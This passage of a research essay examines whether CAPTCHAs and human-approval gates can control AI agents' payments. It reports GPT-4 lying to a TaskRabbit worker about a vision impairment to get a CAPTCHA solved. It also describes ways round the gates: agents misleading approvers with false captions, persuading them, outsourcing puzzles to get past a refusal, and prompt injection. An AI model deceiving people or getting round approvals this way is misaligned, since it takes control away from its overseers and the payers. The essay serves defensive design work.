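| 10 minutes | $0.12 | 417,000 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 hour | $0.72 | 69,000 | 20 hours |

Taking a two-minute test 20 times a day takes a user 40 minutes, or about four working weeks a year. The test deters attackers only from actions worth less than 2.4 cents to them.

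Agents may also produce far more than 20 requests a day. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, 720 of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Two-minute tests for all 720 would take 24 hours.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) calculates the load on reviewers as the number of items multiplied by the time each one takes. When the load exceeds the time available, either requests wait or reviewers spend less time on each. Suppose the finance director can spare two hours a day for reviews and now uses 40 minutes. If requests double every year, she runs out of time in about 19 months.

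### Limits on speed

Counting human work is more useful for limiting how fast a fleet of agents can act than for protecting a single high-risk action. Suppose a retailer runs 1,000 agents that can issue $50 refunds, and a prompt injection makes each one request a refund every minute. Without a gate, the agents pay out 60,000 refunds, worth $3 million, in an hour.

Now suppose each refund needs a two-minute human test that the agents can't pass alone. One person can pass 30 tests an hour. If the retailer has five approvers and the attacker has no other human help, at most 150 refunds go out in the first hour. That limits that hour's loss to $7,500, even if the approvers approve every request.

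An attacker who hires solvers can get around most of this limit. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that the largest service they measured had at least 400 to 500 workers available. At 30 tests an hour each, those workers could pass 12,000 to 15,000 gates an hour for $288 to $360. Capable software could remove the limit altogether. If a machine passes 90% of the time and gets three attempts per gate, a human has to solve only one gate in 1,000 on average, so five helpers could handle the gates for more refunds than the agents can request.

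The retailer could refuse to pay more than 150 refunds an hour. That cap needs no puzzle and works whether a person or a program makes the requests. A human test has an advantage mainly when an attacker spreads requests over many accounts that the service can't link, as happens with spam on websites. Neither method protects the $50,000 payment, since it may be the first request of the hour.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations set a maximum review load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Otherwise, a backlog puts pressure on reviewers to approve requests without reading them.

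A delay can protect a single payment by giving someone time to notice it. The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* announced plans to let banks delay suspicious payments for a further 72 hours while they investigate. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), the rules took effect on 30 October 2024. They apply only if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and the delay can last no longer than necessary.

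A thief can hire someone to solve a puzzle in seconds or minutes, but that worker can't shorten a 72-hour hold. The hold helps only if somebody checks the payment in the meantime. It takes none of the finance director's attention, although an honest supplier has to wait for the money.

### Solving a puzzle and reading a request

The finance director can spend two minutes picking out buses or motorcycles in a puzzle and then approve the payment without having read the payee's name. If she is willing to spend 40 minutes a day on approvals, she could instead spend two minutes reading each of the 20 requests.

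Experiments on security dialogs suggest that effort helps when it directs people to the information they need. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) asked paid online workers to dismiss the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. At first, one line of the dialog showed only a running count of dismissals. Later, that line told workers to choose "no" instead of "yes". The first time the instruction appeared, 14% of people with an ordinary dialog obeyed it, compared with 73% of those who had to retype the line before they could choose "yes". High-contrast colours barely helped, with 15% obeying. A moving highlight that led to the line and a short delay together raised the figure to 59%.

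Retyping also helped people distinguish safe from suspicious software. In another of their experiments, a game website asked visitors to install a program from either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft". Retyping the publisher's name cut installations of the suspicious program from 61% to 32%, while installations of the genuine one fell only from 63% to 60%.

The results were less encouraging for permission requests. A highlight with a ten-second delay reduced approvals of a dangerous request from 51% to 19%, but it also reduced approvals of a harmless one from 57% to 24%. Many people apparently gave up regardless of what the request said. Retyping reduced approvals of the harmless request about as much, but it reduced approvals of the dangerous one further, to 7%. Each group had only about 30 to 40 people.

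When Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the five-minute experiment in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), they also tested people who had seen the dialog only a few times. With an ordinary dialog, the share of people who responded to the change fell to about a third after repetition. It did not fall like this with the two designs that forced people to interact with the changed text.

None of these designs was a CAPTCHA, so the experiments don't directly measure what a puzzle does to an approver's attention. But a CAPTCHA forces people to interact with pictures unrelated to the payment. If the bank wants the finance director to make an effort, it would probably do better to have her type the payee's name and the amount.

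The user may also need more information than the request contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so the user can see the problem only by comparing the file's history with the original instruction.

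Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four approval screens:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
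| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

People made better decisions when the screen gave them more relevant information, and they took longer to read it. The advantage of the last screen over the full log could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They found the two most informative screens considerably more demanding than the short description, which matters for someone who handles 20 approvals a day.

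### Approval fatigue

People who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

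Most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful reviewer would accept them too, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. It doesn't show trust either, because repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver work, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

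Anthropic used these results to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the finance director. But their task resembled hers in that a single dangerous request appeared among many ordinary ones. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were unsafe, which may help explain why people caught 45% of them even with the shortest description.

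Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient about all code.

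The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues think the code spent most of the extra time waiting in a queue. A bank that measured only how long an approval took could therefore mistake a backlog for careful reading.

Some users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

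Asking people for approval less often may not be enough to stop them from approving actions they should refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes the 113-person experiment mentioned earlier more fully. The participants had no professional software background, and seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its task. People who had to approve every action let through about 40% of those seven. Another group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they let through about 60%, mostly by approving the actions when asked. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation if the group with fewer prompts did worse.

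*The Fog of Warnings* found in an online experiment that people who had got used to frequent, unimportant notifications paid less attention to a one-time security warning and were less likely to heed it. So even if the bank asks the finance director to approve only its riskiest payments, her response may depend on how many notifications from other programs she dismisses each day.

Automated review can cut the number of requests far more than Yan's rules did. In the OpenAI snapshot, a second agent reviewed the 720 actions that would have interrupted the user, and the system stopped to ask about only three. The second agent can make mistakes, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

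An organisation can test whether reviewers are reading the requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends adding known-bad requests to the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. The bank could occasionally send the finance director a harmless test payment with the wrong payee and see whether she refuses it. Anthropic's 13.6% is this kind of measurement.

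## What does the test prove when an agent has a person to help it?

The finance director can refuse a bad payment only if she sees it. If the gate checks only the answer to a puzzle, the agent can give the puzzle to someone else or show it to her with a false explanation.

Suppose the bank's test takes two minutes, or one human-work unit, and no program can pass it. The table shows what happens with each kind of human helper, and which of three claims are true in each case: that a human did some work, that the authorised person was present, and that she approved this exact action.

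| Helper | Units of work | Cost to the attacker | What the helper knows | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid stranger | 1 | 2.4 cents | Somebody wants a puzzle solved | Human work |
| Stranger misled about the purpose | 1 | Nothing, or the pay for a pretended task | A false reason for the puzzle | Human work |
| Approver misled about the action | 1 | Nothing | She is approving something, but not this payment | Human work, right person |
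| Approver who solves every test the agent sends her, unread | 1 | Nothing | She isn't checking | Human work, right person |
| Approver who lets the agent buy the answers | 1, by a stranger | 2.4 cents | She isn't checking or solving | Human work |

The third claim is false in every row. The bank can't rely on the second claim either, because it receives the same correct answer each time and the count of work is always one.

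### Paid strangers

A worker at a solving service knows that a customer wants to get past a CAPTCHA. He may also see the website's address, but he doesn't see the payee or the $50,000. By Blocki and Zhou's definition, he still does one full unit of work when he solves the CAPTCHA.

Since February 2026, agents have also been able to hire people for tasks other than puzzles. RentAHuman, a marketplace where both agents and people can post paid tasks, advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles but has far fewer tasks on offer. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected every listing that his searches returned on 31 May, which came to 980 on RentAHuman, one on a rival site and none on another. The posters had already cancelled 531 of the 981.

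YeckehZaare removed advertisements and other entries that weren't tasks, which left 779 listings. Of these, 676 were labeled as posted by a human, 72 as posted by an agent or bot, and 31 as "other". The 72 came from only 20 display names.

Those labels are unreliable. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 listings from the same site in February and could see how each was posted. Of these, 99 came through software connections, yet nearly every listing, including those 99, was labelled "human". The label may therefore hide some agents, but people can also post through software connections, so agents did not necessarily post all 99 on their own. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, says in *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents".

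Completed work is harder to count than listings. The February listings offered 12,049 places for workers, and Mehta and Deshkumar give conflicting figures for the share filled, 2.4% and 0.8%. Posters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no filled places. Some workers may have done the task while applying and never been hired. One of the researchers tested this by following an Instagram page, as a listing required, and sending proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid.

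An attacker who needs only a puzzle answer has little reason to use such a market, because the median February listing paid $25 per worker, about 1,000 times what a solving service charges for a two-minute test. The market matters more for gates that require something a puzzle worker doesn't supply. In YeckehZaare's sample, 31% of listings required workers to prove their identity and 24% required them to use an outside account, such as a social media profile. A hired person could therefore satisfy a gate that checks for a real, unique human with a phone, but would not be a specific person such as the finance director.

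### Strangers misled about the purpose

The best-known case of an AI model misleading a human helper appeared in OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's safety tests. According to the report, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

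A longer transcript, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, makes clear how much the testers contributed. ARC Evals, a group that tested the model's ability to operate on its own, set up the situation as follows:

- **The plan.** The opening instructions told the model that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted to use a solving service called 2Captcha, and that its task was to hire a person to open an account there.
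- **The resources.** The testers supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it.
- **The browser.** The model had no browsing tool. A researcher carried out its typed commands by hand and gave it the contents of each page as text.
- **A hint.** When the model tried to log in to the new 2Captcha account, it met another CAPTCHA and decided to delegate it to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that idea with a line pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

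The model did the rest. It wrote the job description, offered $20, chose the worker and wrote all the messages. After the hint, it asked the worker for more help and sent a screenshot of the CAPTCHA. The worker solved it, but the website then showed a second one. The worker then asked, with a laughing reaction, whether the customer was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, so it invented the vision impairment. ARC Evals withheld the exact wording of its opening instructions, but the published part contains no instruction to lie about being a robot.

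The worker accepted the excuse and answered the second CAPTCHA about five minutes later. By the time the model tried to use the answer, the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher didn't want to press the worker further and stopped there, so the model never got into the account.

The bill shown was $28.64. If opening the account took one CAPTCHA, as described in the model's instructions, the worker solved three in total, at about $9.50 each. That is more than 4,000 times what a solving service charges for a short puzzle, but the bill also covered setting up the account.

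This worker was paid, and was misled about who was asking and why they needed help. But the model had truthfully told the worker that the answers were for logging in to 2Captcha. A stranger who solves the bank's puzzle thinking it belongs to a game or a survey knows much less, and has less reason to ask questions. Such help can also be free, so even an agent without money, such as Claude Mythos 5 in the PyPI incident, could use it.

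### Approvers misled about the action

If the agent puts a false caption above the puzzle, the finance director still spends two minutes solving it. At $60 an hour, that is $2 of her time, and the attacker pays nothing. She was present and did the work, but she approved a different payment from the one in the caption.

Instead of lying about the payment, the agent could show her the real one and argue for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) gives some idea of how well this might work. In three of its experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation with either an AI model or a human persuader. The AI models changed people's ratings more than any group of human persuaders did. They beat elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, by 4.6 percentage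 points. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

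The AI models' advantage seems to have come from writing more, and faster. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models lost their advantage over coached debaters. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

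This is only indirect evidence about the bank. Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask anyone to break a rule, approve a payment or help a program past a security check. Participants could lose at most £1, while the finance director could lose her job. The participants had volunteered for a paid study and talked to a stranger, usually for 10 to 14 minutes. The finance director may have worked with the agent for months, which could make her trust it more or make her better at spotting odd requests.

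The effects on policy views also faded, from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This does little to protect the bank, because a transfer needs her agreement only once.

The agent may not need to persuade the approver, since most of Anthropic's paid testers let a dangerous command through without being persuaded. Persuasion matters more when the approver has noticed something wrong and asks about it, as the TaskRabbit worker did. The bank could keep the agent's arguments off the approval screen by writing the screen's text itself, but the agent could still make its case by email or chat.

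### Approvers who hand over approval

The finance director may decide that the agent is reliable and stop checking its payments. If she still solves every puzzle herself, she spends two minutes on each payment without judging whether it should be made. She has consented in general to whatever the agent does, but she did so before it chose the payee, so her consent would also cover a payment that an outsider inserted through a prompt injection.

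She also has a reason to stop solving the puzzles herself. Twenty two-minute tests a day cost $40 of her time, while a solving service would solve them for 48 cents. If the bank made the test longer, both figures would rise in proportion, so she would save even more by passing the work to someone else.

People do hand over this kind of control. The users who reported mishandled files had set their agents to act without asking. Those reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how common the practice is. Many of these users were probably making a reasonable trade between convenience and risk on their own computers. The finance director, however, is risking her company's money, and the bank believes she is checking.

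Some researchers design approval protocols to resist an approver who cooperates with the agent. A CAPTCHA offers no protection against such an approver, because she can let anyone supply the few letters or clicks it requires.

### Would a human helper refuse or report?

An agent forced to involve a person is arguably still safer than an agent acting alone. The person might find the request suspicious and refuse or warn somebody, which a program that reads distorted letters will not do.

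How much this helps depends partly on whether the person reports the request or just declines it. Let a be the share of people who would help, and r the share who would report the request in time for the bank to stop the payment. The rest say no and forget about it. If the attacker keeps asking until somebody either helps or reports, then:

chance that the attacker gets help first = a / (a + r)

If 10% of people help and 10% report, the attacker succeeds half the time, even though 90% of people would not help. If 10% help and only 1% report, the attacker succeeds 91% of the time. Silent refusals drop out of the formula because they only make the attacker ask more people. Asking more people takes time, though, which matters if the puzzle expires within minutes. Besides stopping one payment, a report might lead the company to shut the agent down.

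The argument works best when the helper sees the whole action. If an agent asks a person to approve "$50,000 to a new account", the person can see what they might object to. But people in the experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Anthropic still approved many unsafe requests that they could see, so seeing the action is necessary but may not be enough.

Workers on hiring markets often see a task without its purpose. Pérez Colomé describes a listing that offered €9 to walk slowly in circles outside Porto City Hall for ten minutes and record a video. The listing gave no reason, and somebody did the task. It looks harmless, so the worker would have had nothing to report even if it had been part of a harmful plan.

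Some workers may accept a task even when its purpose is more suspicious. One listing in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample was for help with one-time login codes, the kind that banks send to confirm a customer's identity. It drew 79 applications, against a median of 29 per listing. But it also paid $60, well above the median, and the applicants may not have understood what the poster wanted. Neither study of the market surveyed workers' views of the tasks, so the share who would refuse or report them is unknown.

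The operator of a market can notice a pattern more easily than any one worker, because it can see everything a poster requests. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. They tested the rules on the same listings they had already studied, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. Posters could also reword their requests to avoid being flagged. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, argues that filters also need to recognise harmful combinations of steps that look benign one at a time.

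The argument fails when the helper sees only a puzzle. Nearly everyone will help, and r is close to zero because there is nothing to report. Even a worker who saw the bank's address and became suspicious could tell the bank only that somebody had wanted a puzzle solved, not which payment it was for.

A CAPTCHA gate also lets the agent bypass the finance director's refusal. Suppose the agent shows her the real payment and she says no. The test has no way to record her answer, so the bank never receives it. The agent can then send the same picture to a solving service, and the bank will release the $50,000 when it receives the right letters.

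## How can a human test be tied to one specific action?

AltaVista's 1998 test tied each answer to one request, but the person typing the letters might never have seen that request. A bank's gate has to show the approver the exact action and treat the approval as valid only for that action. This requirement is called action binding.

### Four steps

For the $50,000 transfer, the bank can bind the approval like this:

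1. It fixes the action. The bank records every detail that affects the outcome, including the amount, the currency, the date and the payee's account number, and keeps the record where the agent can't change it. A nickname such as "our paper supplier" isn't enough, because somebody could later change the account behind it.
2. It displays the action. The bank writes what the finance director sees, and takes the details from its own record rather than from the agent's description.
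3. It makes the response depend on the action, so that a response given for one payment doesn't work for another.
4. It accepts the response once, and only before a deadline. Otherwise the agent could use one approval to pay the same invoice twice, or save it until after the supplier has cancelled the order.

If the director's response is a six-digit code, the third and fourth steps can be a single calculation:

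code = six digits taken from H(K, A, n, t)

H is a hash function, K is a secret that only the bank and the director's device hold, A is the recorded action, n is a number the bank uses for only one request, and t is the deadline. If the agent changes one digit of the account number, the bank calculates an unrelated code, which has a one-in-a-million chance of matching the director's. With a CAPTCHA, the bank can store the right answer with the recorded payment and delete both after one use, so it doesn't need the formula.

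These four steps take little computing. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a gateway that follows all of them for AI agents' actions. The gateway took 3.5 milliseconds to prepare an approval request and 3.4 milliseconds to check the response.

### If the payee can change after approval

Suppose the bank skips the third step. The agent submits payment 88, for $50,000 to an account ending in 2291. The bank shows the finance director the true details, and she checks them against the invoice and approves. The bank then marks payment 88 as approved. A minute later, the agent edits payment 88 so that the account ends in 7730. When the bank sends the money, it looks up payment 88, finds it marked as approved, and pays the wrong account.

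She was present and read the request carefully, and the display was accurate. Extra human work would not have helped, because all of it would have come before the change.

The same thing can happen when an approval covers a whole session or every use of one tool. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that carries out an agent's actions. They could measure how approvals were tied to actions in eight of them, and in four of those, the action that ran could differ from the one the user had approved. In their simulations, changing an action after approval always worked when the approval was tied only to a session, and never when it was tied to the action.

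One recommended approach is for the service to carry out its own stored copy of the action, rather than whatever the agent sends after the approval. The bank then doesn't need to compare the agent's later request with the approved one, and the agent's edit to payment 88 has no effect.

### Human work attached to a message

Blocki and Zhou suggested a way to bind human work to an email. In their scheme, Alice wants to show Bob that a person put some effort into a message. Her computer feeds the sender, the recipient and the text into an obfuscated puzzle generator, which produces a CAPTCHA that depends on all three. Alice solves it, and her computer hashes the message with her answer and sends the hash with the email. Bob's computer generates the same CAPTCHA from the message that arrived. Bob solves it too, and his hash matches Alice's only if the message is the one she did the work for.

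This version has two practical problems. Bob has to solve a CAPTCHA for every message he checks, so checking takes as much human work as sending. The puzzle also depends only on the sender, the recipient and the text, so one solve would cover a thousand copies of the same message.

A full proof of human work avoids the first problem, since a computer can check it. The agent's computer would start the proof from the payment record instead of from a list of transactions. If the record included a number that the bank uses only once, that would also solve the second problem. Changing the payee would produce a different puzzle, so the old proof would no longer be valid.

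The proof shows only that somebody worked on this payment. Blocki and Zhou wrote that Bob learns only that "a human (possibly Alice)" spent time and energy on the message, and that he would need other tools, such as digital signatures, to know it was Alice. The picture shows nothing about the message, so an agent could still buy the work from a stranger who never sees the payment.

For some purposes, it helps if a puzzle reveals nothing about what it is for, because it can then be given safely to a stranger. In a variant of their password scheme, which they describe as a heuristic without a security proof, Blocki and Zhou want a busy user to be able to pay strangers to solve his login puzzles without giving away his password. An approval puzzle should reveal its purpose, because the bank wants whoever answers to know what the answer will do.

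### Payment details inside the puzzle

*Breaking e-Banking CAPTCHAs*, by Li, Shah and colleagues, describes how some banks around 2010 tied a CAPTCHA to a specific transfer. When a customer requested a transfer, the bank sent back a distorted image containing the transfer's details and a one-time number. The customer checked the details and typed the number to confirm. One Chinese bank's image contained an instruction to check the information carefully, followed by the recipient's account, the recipient's name and the amount. About 800 German banks used another scheme of this kind.

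In theory, this covers all four steps. The bank writes the display, the number belongs to one payment, and the customer must look at the image containing the details to find the number. It also needs no special hardware, which made it cheap for banks and customers. But the design works only if software on the customer's computer can neither read the image nor redraw it.

In 2010, Li and colleagues broke all three transaction schemes they found, along with 41 CAPTCHAs that banks used for logins, with success rates at or close to 100%.

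The tests by Song and colleagues showed that image-reading software has improved a great deal since then, so an agent could probably read the one-time number and confirm its own payment without showing the finance director anything.

The bank can't fix this by distorting the picture more, because the finance director has to read it too. A German account number has 22 characters. If she reads each distorted character correctly 99% of the time, she gets the whole number right only 80% of the time. She may then learn to ignore small differences between the picture and the invoice. An ordinary CAPTCHA doesn't have this problem, because people need the distorted word only to pass the test.

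A hired worker would at least see the amount and the payee, but he has no way of knowing whether the transfer is legitimate.

Li and colleagues also expected attackers to hire people to solve bank CAPTCHAs, since a bank account is worth far more than an email account. They concluded that banks should replace these CAPTCHAs, or at least combine them with something else. They favoured a separate device with its own display that signs the payment data, so the customer can be sure that "what she sees is what she signs". However, the bank or the customer has to pay for the device.

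### Codes linked to an amount and a payee

European law already requires banks to tie authentication to the specific payment for many online payments. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers strong customer authentication, in which the payer uses at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. This evidence produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once.

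Online payments must also follow a rule called dynamic linking. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate the code. The bank must also protect the details on the payer's screen against tampering. The UK has a parallel rule in the FCA's *Article 5 Dynamic linking*.

The regulation also requires a bank to block access after at most five failed attempts in a row, so someone guessing a six-digit code has at most a five in a million chance of succeeding before the block. A CAPTCHA gate can't be nearly as strict, because honest people fail CAPTCHAs far more often than they mistype a code.

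According to the law firm Ashurst, strong customer authentication will still be required when an AI agent initiates a payment for a payer. Another law firm, Freshfields (2026), notes that payment companies have yet to work out whether they can ensure that an agent's payments match the payer's instructions. Dynamic linking doesn't solve this problem. If the agent chooses the wrong supplier and the finance director approves the payment, the code will be correctly linked to that supplier.

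The rules also leave gaps that matter more for an agent than for a person at a keyboard. When a payer approves a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the list of payees, but the wording doesn't require it to fix how much each payee receives. If a batch contains $50,000 for a supplier and $50 for a courier, swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor the payees.

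A bank may also skip authentication for payees on the customer's list of trusted beneficiaries. Adding a supplier to the list requires authentication, but the exemption doesn't limit the size of later payments. If the finance director adds the payee, she has in effect approved the $50,000 transfer before anybody requested it. The exemption for small payments is much tighter, covering payments of up to €30 and requiring the bank to authenticate the payer again before €200 has left the account. Some corporate payment systems are exempt altogether if regulators consider them at least as secure, so dynamic linking might not apply to the company in this example.

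The gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues handles repeat payments more strictly than a list of trusted payees. An approver can allow similar actions in future, but the recipient stays fixed, and the gateway limits the amount, the number of uses and how long the permission lasts. The first decision still has to be careful. When a simulated approver approved 30% of requests without reading them, offering this option raised the success rate of one kind of attack from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later uses.

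The EU is replacing its payment rules. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. The new regulation's measures will apply 18 to 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, so the 2018 rules remain in force for now. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* says that banks will have to check the payee against the account number before making a transfer, unless existing rules on instant payments already require it. That should make the display more useful, because the finance director is more likely to recognise a supplier's name than its account number.

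### A display the agent cannot write

A signer should see exactly what the signature covers. This fails when whoever controls the display gains from a mismatch, and an agent often controls the chat window or terminal where its user approves actions. Kodathala and colleagues therefore say that an approval protects against a compromised agent only if the agent can't produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that then takes place.

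The table applies this to the approvals discussed so far.

| Approval | Can the agent get it without the finance director? | What it covers | Who writes what she reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in the agent's chat | Yes | Nothing specific | The agent |
| Ordinary CAPTCHA | Yes, by solving it or hiring a stranger | At most the request stored with it | The agent, through its caption |
| Proof of human work on a payment | Yes, by hiring a stranger | The whole payment record | The agent |
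| Banking CAPTCHA | Yes, by reading the number | The payment in the picture | The bank, unless software redraws the picture |
| Dynamically linked code | No, if the agent can't reach her password and device | Amount and payee | The bank |
| Gateway by Kodathala and colleagues | No, if the agent can't reach the gateway or her phone | Every detail of the action | The gateway |

To measure how much the display matters, they ran versions of their gateway that each lacked one property. In one version, the agent wrote the text on the approval card, whereas the full gateway wrote it from the stored action. They replayed 609 combinations of an ordinary task and a harmful instruction from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents' resistance to hidden instructions, and had the agent falsely describe what it was doing.

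The attack succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the card and 3% of the time when the gateway wrote it. Every success with the gateway's card came from an action that the gateway's policy allowed without requiring anyone's approval.

No people took part in any of these experiments. The approver in the 3% result was a program that compared every detail on the card with the user's task, and Kodathala and colleagues call it better than any person. They also tried a program that believed the agent's explanation whenever the card included one. The gateway's card included one in a box marked as untrusted, and the attack succeeded against this program 54% of the time with either card. Removing the box reduced the success rate to 5%. A bank should probably leave the agent's explanation off the approval screen.

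Showing only the payee and the amount, instead of the full card, raised the attack success rate from 6% to 20% in tests with a simulated approver that sometimes missed small differences and an agent that described its actions honestly. The difference comes largely from actions such as emails, where the harm can be in the text or in an extra recipient. For a bank transfer, the payee and the amount cover most of the details that matter.

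Kodathala and colleagues also checked the design with Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols. They proved that an action runs only if the approver approved that action. For this proof they assumed, among other things, that she decides from the gateway's part of the card and not from the agent's explanation. Without that assumption, they could still prove that her phone had signed the right action, but not that she had approved it.

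In a separate experiment, 15 current language models from nine companies acted as approvers. Each model judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked somewhat suspicious. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the gateway's card, with every model improving. But they also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, compared with none when they saw only the description.

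Most of those mistaken refusals occurred because the researchers had used placeholder text where a real message or report would be, and the models refused to send it. Without those cases, the rate would be about 2%. For a finance director with 20 payments a day, 16% would mean about three mistaken refusals a day and 2% would mean two a week, although routine payments should look less suspicious than these test cases did.

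An AI approver cost about a tenth of a cent per decision in this experiment. The bank could use one to screen payments before the finance director sees them. The AI can't replace her where the bank needs her consent, and its results, like those of the simulated approvers, are weak evidence of how often people would notice a bad payment. The closest evidence on people, an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, is less encouraging. Showing people the exact details of an action reduced their approvals of unsafe requests only modestly, though many of those requests looked harmless without their history.

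Repeated requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated approver, even when the gateway limited how often the agent could ask.

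## What would show that the authorised person approved?

Once the bank has tied an approval to one exact payment, it still has to know that the finance director gave that approval. Breckenridge and colleagues formally define what this requires, and call a gate that meets their definition an inalienable human-in-the-loop protocol (I-HITL) because the agent can't remove the human's approval from it.

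### Two properties

Breckenridge and colleagues model a human, a service and a platform. In this case, the finance director can reach the bank only through the platform, which is the computer the agent runs on, and the agent controls everything the platform does. Few agents have that much control today, but the researchers point out that agents have already escaped from restricted environments, and that developers are building them into more and more kinds of computer.

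A protocol consists of three procedures. Enrol gives the bank a verification key, vk. Approve takes a message m, such as "pay $50,000 to the account ending in 2291", and gives the bank a proof π. Verify takes vk, m and π and returns 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. The finance director has approved m only if she received a request for m and decided to say yes.

A secure protocol needs two properties:

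- **Completeness.** If nobody interferes and she approves m, then Verify(vk, m, π) = 1.
- **Approval-binding.** If an attacker can produce any m and π for which Verify(vk, m, π) = 1, then she approved m.

Approval-binding and completeness are separate requirements, since a bank could meet the first alone by rejecting every payment and the second alone by paying every request. Approval-binding has to hold against an attacker who interferes from enrolment onwards, starts any number of approvals, and chooses which requests the authorised person approves. Even if she approved a hundred other payments, the bank would still have to reject one she had not approved.

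### Why the agent's platform is not enough

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol has both properties if everything between the human and the service passes through the agent's platform. The attacker in the proof impersonates her:

1. The protocol prescribes how the finance director responds to each message. The agent runs a copy of those instructions on the platform.
2. During enrolment, the agent gives the copy every message meant for her and sends the copy's replies to the bank.
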